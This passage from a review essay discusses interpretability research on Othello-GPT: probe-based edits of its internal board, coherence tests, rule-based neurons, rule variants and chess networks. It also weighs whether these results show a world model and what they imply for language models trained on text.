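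One of Baldwin's failed edits is good evidence that the network uses the board. The edit was meant to flip the disc on a1, but it also flipped b2 because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. The network then gave a low probability to b4, which was legal on the board Baldwin had intended but illegal on the board the probe read after the edit.

More recent work has mostly edited all the layers at once. Lee and colleagues did this on 1,000 positions and reduced mistakes to nearly zero, even when they changed several squares at a time. They tried a range of edit strengths for each position, so this result is closer to a best case than to typical performance. Chawla and colleagues also edited all eight layers, and noted in 2026 that the effects of single-layer edits remained an open question.

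### Late in the game

The Harvard edits became less effective as games went on. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network might rely only on surface statistics late in the game, when far fewer continuations are possible. In the earlier project report, Chiu and colleagues suspected that their measure, not the network, caused the decline.

That suspicion is plausible because most squares are full late in a game, and the network should give those squares low scores whichever of the two last moves was played. If this makes the logits more similar before the edit, the edit has less room to increase their similarity. For instance, if the similarity starts at 0.95, even a perfect edit can add only 0.05. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain would correct for this.

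Passes may also contribute. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu assumed that the players alternate throughout the list of moves, but passes break this pattern, mostly near the end. After a single pass, labels based on strict alternation would swap "mine" and "yours".

Nanda and colleagues found independent evidence of a change as the game goes on. For each position, they looked for the first layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the final linear map ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. If the network always worked out its moves from the complete board, the board should come first. From about move 30 onwards, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. The trend persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible.

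Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu suggest that the network has simpler methods for the endgame. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network might predict legal moves well from whether a square is empty and a few facts about its surroundings. Such a rule would be a surface statistic, or close to one.

However, the network doesn't rely only on such rules. When Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of mistakes fell from 1.99 to 0.11, a reduction of 94%, compared with 96% in their main experiment. The board therefore still influences the network's moves late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several mechanisms for choosing moves, or that it may make a rough prediction in early layers and correct it later using the board. Either would fit the view of Li, Viégas and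 Wattenberg that the board explains only part of the network's behaviour and that brittle rules of thumb explain some of the rest.

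## Whether this amounts to a world model

Hazineh and colleagues define a world model as "the encoding of semantic information about the true causal process" in a network's activations. Others require more, so people can accept the results of every experiment on Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

### Three senses of the term

Chawla and colleagues' definition of a game helps to separate the senses of "world model". They describe a game as a starting board, a rule *V* that gives the legal moves on any board, and a rule *U* that gives the next board from the current board and a move.

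In the weakest sense, a network has a world model if its activations contain enough information to recover the current board. Chawla and colleagues use the term this way. They distinguish it from its use in reinforcement learning, where a world model predicts the results of an action.

A stronger sense also requires the board to drive the predictions, so that the network in effect applies *V* to the board it represents. The strongest sense requires the network to represent *U* coherently, so that two games that lead to the same board produce the same predictions for every later move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) come close to this sense in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where they call a world model a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism". Under a homomorphism, updating the real board and then translating it into the network's representation gives the same result as translating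 first and then updating.

The Harvard probes are evidence for a world model in the weakest sense. The single-layer edits are evidence that the network uses the board, though only in the middle layers of the deeper networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's experiments only concern the board at a single moment, so they did not test for coherent dynamics. Their phrase "true causal process" might suggest that they did, since in Othello that process includes the rules.

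### From Othello to language models

Hazineh and colleagues present their work as a basis for studying foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots. Getting from Othello to those models takes three premises:

1. Training a network only to predict the next move gives it an internal board.
2. The network uses that board to make its predictions.
3. Training on text is similar to training on Othello moves in the ways that matter.

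If all three hold, language models probably also build and use internal models of what their text describes.

The simplest objection to the first premise is that the network has memorised which moves follow which. *Representation in large language models* (2025) responds by citing the network that Li's group trained without a quarter of the game tree. A look-up table would have no entries for the missing games.

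Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a harder objection, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer. A climate model may contain jet streams without having any variable that represents one. A suitable classifier could find them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Similarly, a probe might find a board in Othello-GPT even if the model doesn't understand the board.

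Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network stored the board linearly, in terms that match the game as a player sees it, though it could have stored it in a tangled form. This alone doesn't show that the network has a world model. Climate models store wind speeds, and a jet stream is a band of fast wind, so a simple classifier might find jet streams in those models too.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also cite as evidence the recognisable grid that the squares formed when they reduced the probe's directions at layer 7 to two dimensions. They acknowledge that Li's group had found a weaker grid even in probes trained on random projections of the moves. Lee and colleagues' later comparison with artificial activations makes it less likely that the method alone produced the pattern, but nobody has shown that the network uses the grid.

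A common objection to the second premise is that a probe may read information the network never uses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to recovering a word from the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. For an activation to represent something, they require it to carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Edits to the board address the second condition directly and are also the best answer to the jet-stream objection.

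Beckmann and Queloz conclude that Othello-GPT has "state-of-the-world understanding", the middle tier of their scheme, above having concepts and below grasping general principles. They call this understanding dynamic because the network updates its representation of the board during a game, whereas a fact such as Marie Curie's profession stays fixed after training. They accept that the network may switch to shortcuts near the end of a game.

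The third premise is the most doubtful. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit fly in biology because it deals with a small, closed world in which nothing is hidden. One way to address this doubt is to vary the data, the rules and the network, and see whether the result still holds.

### A board built from local rules

A network can represent the board and use that representation, but compute it in an unexpected way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on 2024 work that found neurons in Othello-GPT that behave like if-then rules. One neuron in the second layer responds when the last move was a4 and there are discs on b4 and c4. It then shifts the activation towards representing b4, c4 and d4 as belonging to the player who just moved.

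This is correct if the new disc captured along that line. It can be wrong if the move captured in another direction, and other neurons then have to outweigh it. Such errors suggest that the activations can also meet Millière and Buckner's third condition, because an early layer can misrepresent the board.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a flow chart of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 6, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still made legal moves when the researchers replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

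They also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the prediction in the way their trees describe. But the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must support the same prediction.

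Othello-GPT could hardly work like a person replaying the game one move at a time. An attention head can only use what earlier positions had computed by the same depth. If the board after move 20 is not complete until layer 6, it comes too late to help layers 1 to 6 compute the board after move 21. With eight layers and up to 59 moves, the network has to do much of the work in parallel. Its method can be read as a bag of heuristics instead of a world model, but an ordinary Othello program also checks one line at a time, and someone who saw only those checks might not recognise the general rule behind them.

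A board computed from local rules is therefore just as much a world model in the two weaker senses. How the board is computed matters more for coherence, because a general rule works on every board, while a collection of separately learned rules might fail on boards that were rare in training. Li's group found that the network still predicted the right moves after they edited its internal board into positions that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the network applies *V* broadly, but weaker evidence about *U*, because the edit supplied the board and the network didn't have to work it out from the moves.

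### Whether the same board leads to the same predictions

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of coherence that needs no probes. The test treats a game as a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. Let *L*(*q*) be the set of legal continuations from state *q*, and *Lₘ*(*s*) the set that the network accepts after a list of moves *s*. In practice, a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%. The network has recovered the game if *Lₘ*(*s*) = *L*(*q*) for every state *q* and every list *s* that leads to *q*.

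A network that always got the next move exactly right would pass this test, but one that is nearly right might still encode almost nothing about the state. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same board. They sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one list, and the network fails if it rejects any of them after the other. The distinction test uses two lists that lead to different boards. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as distinguishing the boards that actually do so, and recall is the share of all truly distinguishing continuations that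 the network identifies. In a separate detour test, the researchers replace some of the network's moves with random legal ones and check whether it can still finish the game legally.

They applied these tests to the two networks released by Li's group. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
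| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The network trained on random games comes close to having a world model in the strongest sense, but the one trained on championship games does not, although it makes legal moves when no one intervenes on it.

The compression test, on which the championship network scored zero, is stricter than it looks. The network gives little probability to legal moves that experts would avoid, so such a move could get just over 1% after one list and just under 1% after another. One such mismatch in 30 continuations is enough to fail. The detour result is more convincing because that test requires only legal play. Even so, the championship network trained on about 140,000 games and the other on 20 million, so the comparison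 cannot separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount.

These results also weaken one of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. The championship network's predictions depend on discs all over the board, and they take this as a sign that it grasps the board as a connected system. But this is the network that fails the coherence tests. Its predictions may depend on so many discs only because many features of a position correlate with expert moves.

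In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the random-game network gave to illegal moves as a game went on. Averaged over 1,000 games, it stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li's group reported, which counted only the top prediction and covered all stages of the game. The late rise fits the idea that the network relies more on simple cues when few squares are left, but doesn't prove it.

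Cao and colleagues also examined the activations when a game contains an illegal move. They divided illegal moves into moves onto occupied squares, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds from each other.

A cruder detector, which used no labels, measured how much the activation changed from one move to the next. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore contain information about whether a move was allowed and about the resulting board. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses this information.

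### Other rules, other networks and chess

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two conflicting sets of rules at once, with 20 million games of each. In one variant of Othello, a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the enclosed line. In another, captured discs disappear, and a player can move next to any of their own discs. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the networks had not built a separate board for each game.

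The same list of moves can produce different boards under different rules. With the first variant, the network tracked both possibilities, and a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules its predictions favoured. The researchers measured this on moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, 48% went to those legal in standard Othello. Steering the circuit towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way cut it to 1%.

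With the disappearing discs, move lists that fit both games are very rare in training. By move 10, only about 19 games out of the 20 million in that variant's training set would still be ambiguous. On such lists, probes at layer 5 recover the standard board with 99% accuracy but the variant's board with 67%. The network's representation of the alternative board decayed in this variant, where it would almost never improve predictions, but persisted where it would often do so.

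Yuan and Søgaard retrained seven existing language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is hard to explain, because a model that is almost always right about one move should usually be right about the next. Earlier training on text often made the results worse. After training on all the championship games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with earlier text training and 5.6% without it.

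Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were often very similar to the other model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 between GPT-2 and Bart in one comparison. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

Similarity between models' activations is probably weaker evidence of a world model. Two models can have similar activations because both encode the same list of moves, even if neither represents the board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, and with random games their top predictions were illegal roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The study does show that learning to make legal Othello moves doesn't depend on one small architecture.

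In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The network recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time. They then edited its activations to remove the piece it was most likely to move, and measured how much probability it gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

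This figure was 41% with no edit, because the network already gave some probability to moves by other pieces. Edits based on linear probes raised it to 88%. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set, left it at 41%. The probe's direction mattered, since a random edit of the same size as the linear one left the top prediction unchanged in about 99% of cases.

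Davis and colleagues also found that different games leading to the same position produced more similar activations than random pairs did, especially in deeper layers. This suggests that a network trained on human games can also learn to recognise a position regardless of how it arose. But two routes to the same position usually share many moves and have similar lengths. A fairer comparison would use pairs of games that overlap just as much but end in different positions.

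### How later work uses the Harvard paper

Researchers mostly cite the Harvard paper as a follow-up to the original Othello study. Vafa and colleagues list it among the works that developed the game as a test of world models, and Cao and colleagues cite it for the linear probes and the edits. Singh and colleagues credit it with extending the linear result to networks of different sizes, down to one layer and one attention head. They repeat the claim that the smallest network has a linear world representation, even though its probe recovers only about half of what the flips add to the board.

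The comparison of layers has had less influence. Chawla and colleagues trace their method to work by Li's and Nanda's groups and do not cite Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu. Beckmann and Queloz also base their discussion of the linear board representation on work by Nanda's group.

### What a small model of a known game can show about text

Othello-GPT, with about 25 million parameters, is a counterexample to the claim that learning to predict sequences can only produce surface statistics. One clear case is enough to refute that claim, even if the model is small and its world is simple. Because the true board state is known, researchers can also use Othello-GPT to check their methods, which is how they discovered that the choice of labels could hide a linear representation of the board.

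The study cannot show how often models trained on text form similar internal models. Othello with random play is an unusually favourable case, because the board and the player to move determine exactly which moves are possible, and no strategy affects the choice between them. A network therefore predicts best by tracking the board. The next word of a text also depends on the writer's purpose, style and mistakes, so a model can often improve its predictions without learning more about the situation described. Even within Othello, the championship network predicts expert games well but lacks a coherent model of the rules.

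Millions of random games also expose a network to many unusual positions, while people rarely write down every variation of an event. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Those trained on shortest paths did badly on both the compression and the distinction tests. One trained on random walks distinguished different locations almost perfectly but still failed the compression test half the time. It had also trained on far more routes, so the amount of data may again explain part of the difference.

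The same researchers also tested language models, using puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues could be true usually differed between the two sets, giving it a compression score of only 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test examined only its answers. A model could track the arrangements in its activations and still make mistakes when putting them into words. Testing this would require probing and editing activations on text whose underlying state is fully known, as in these puzzles.
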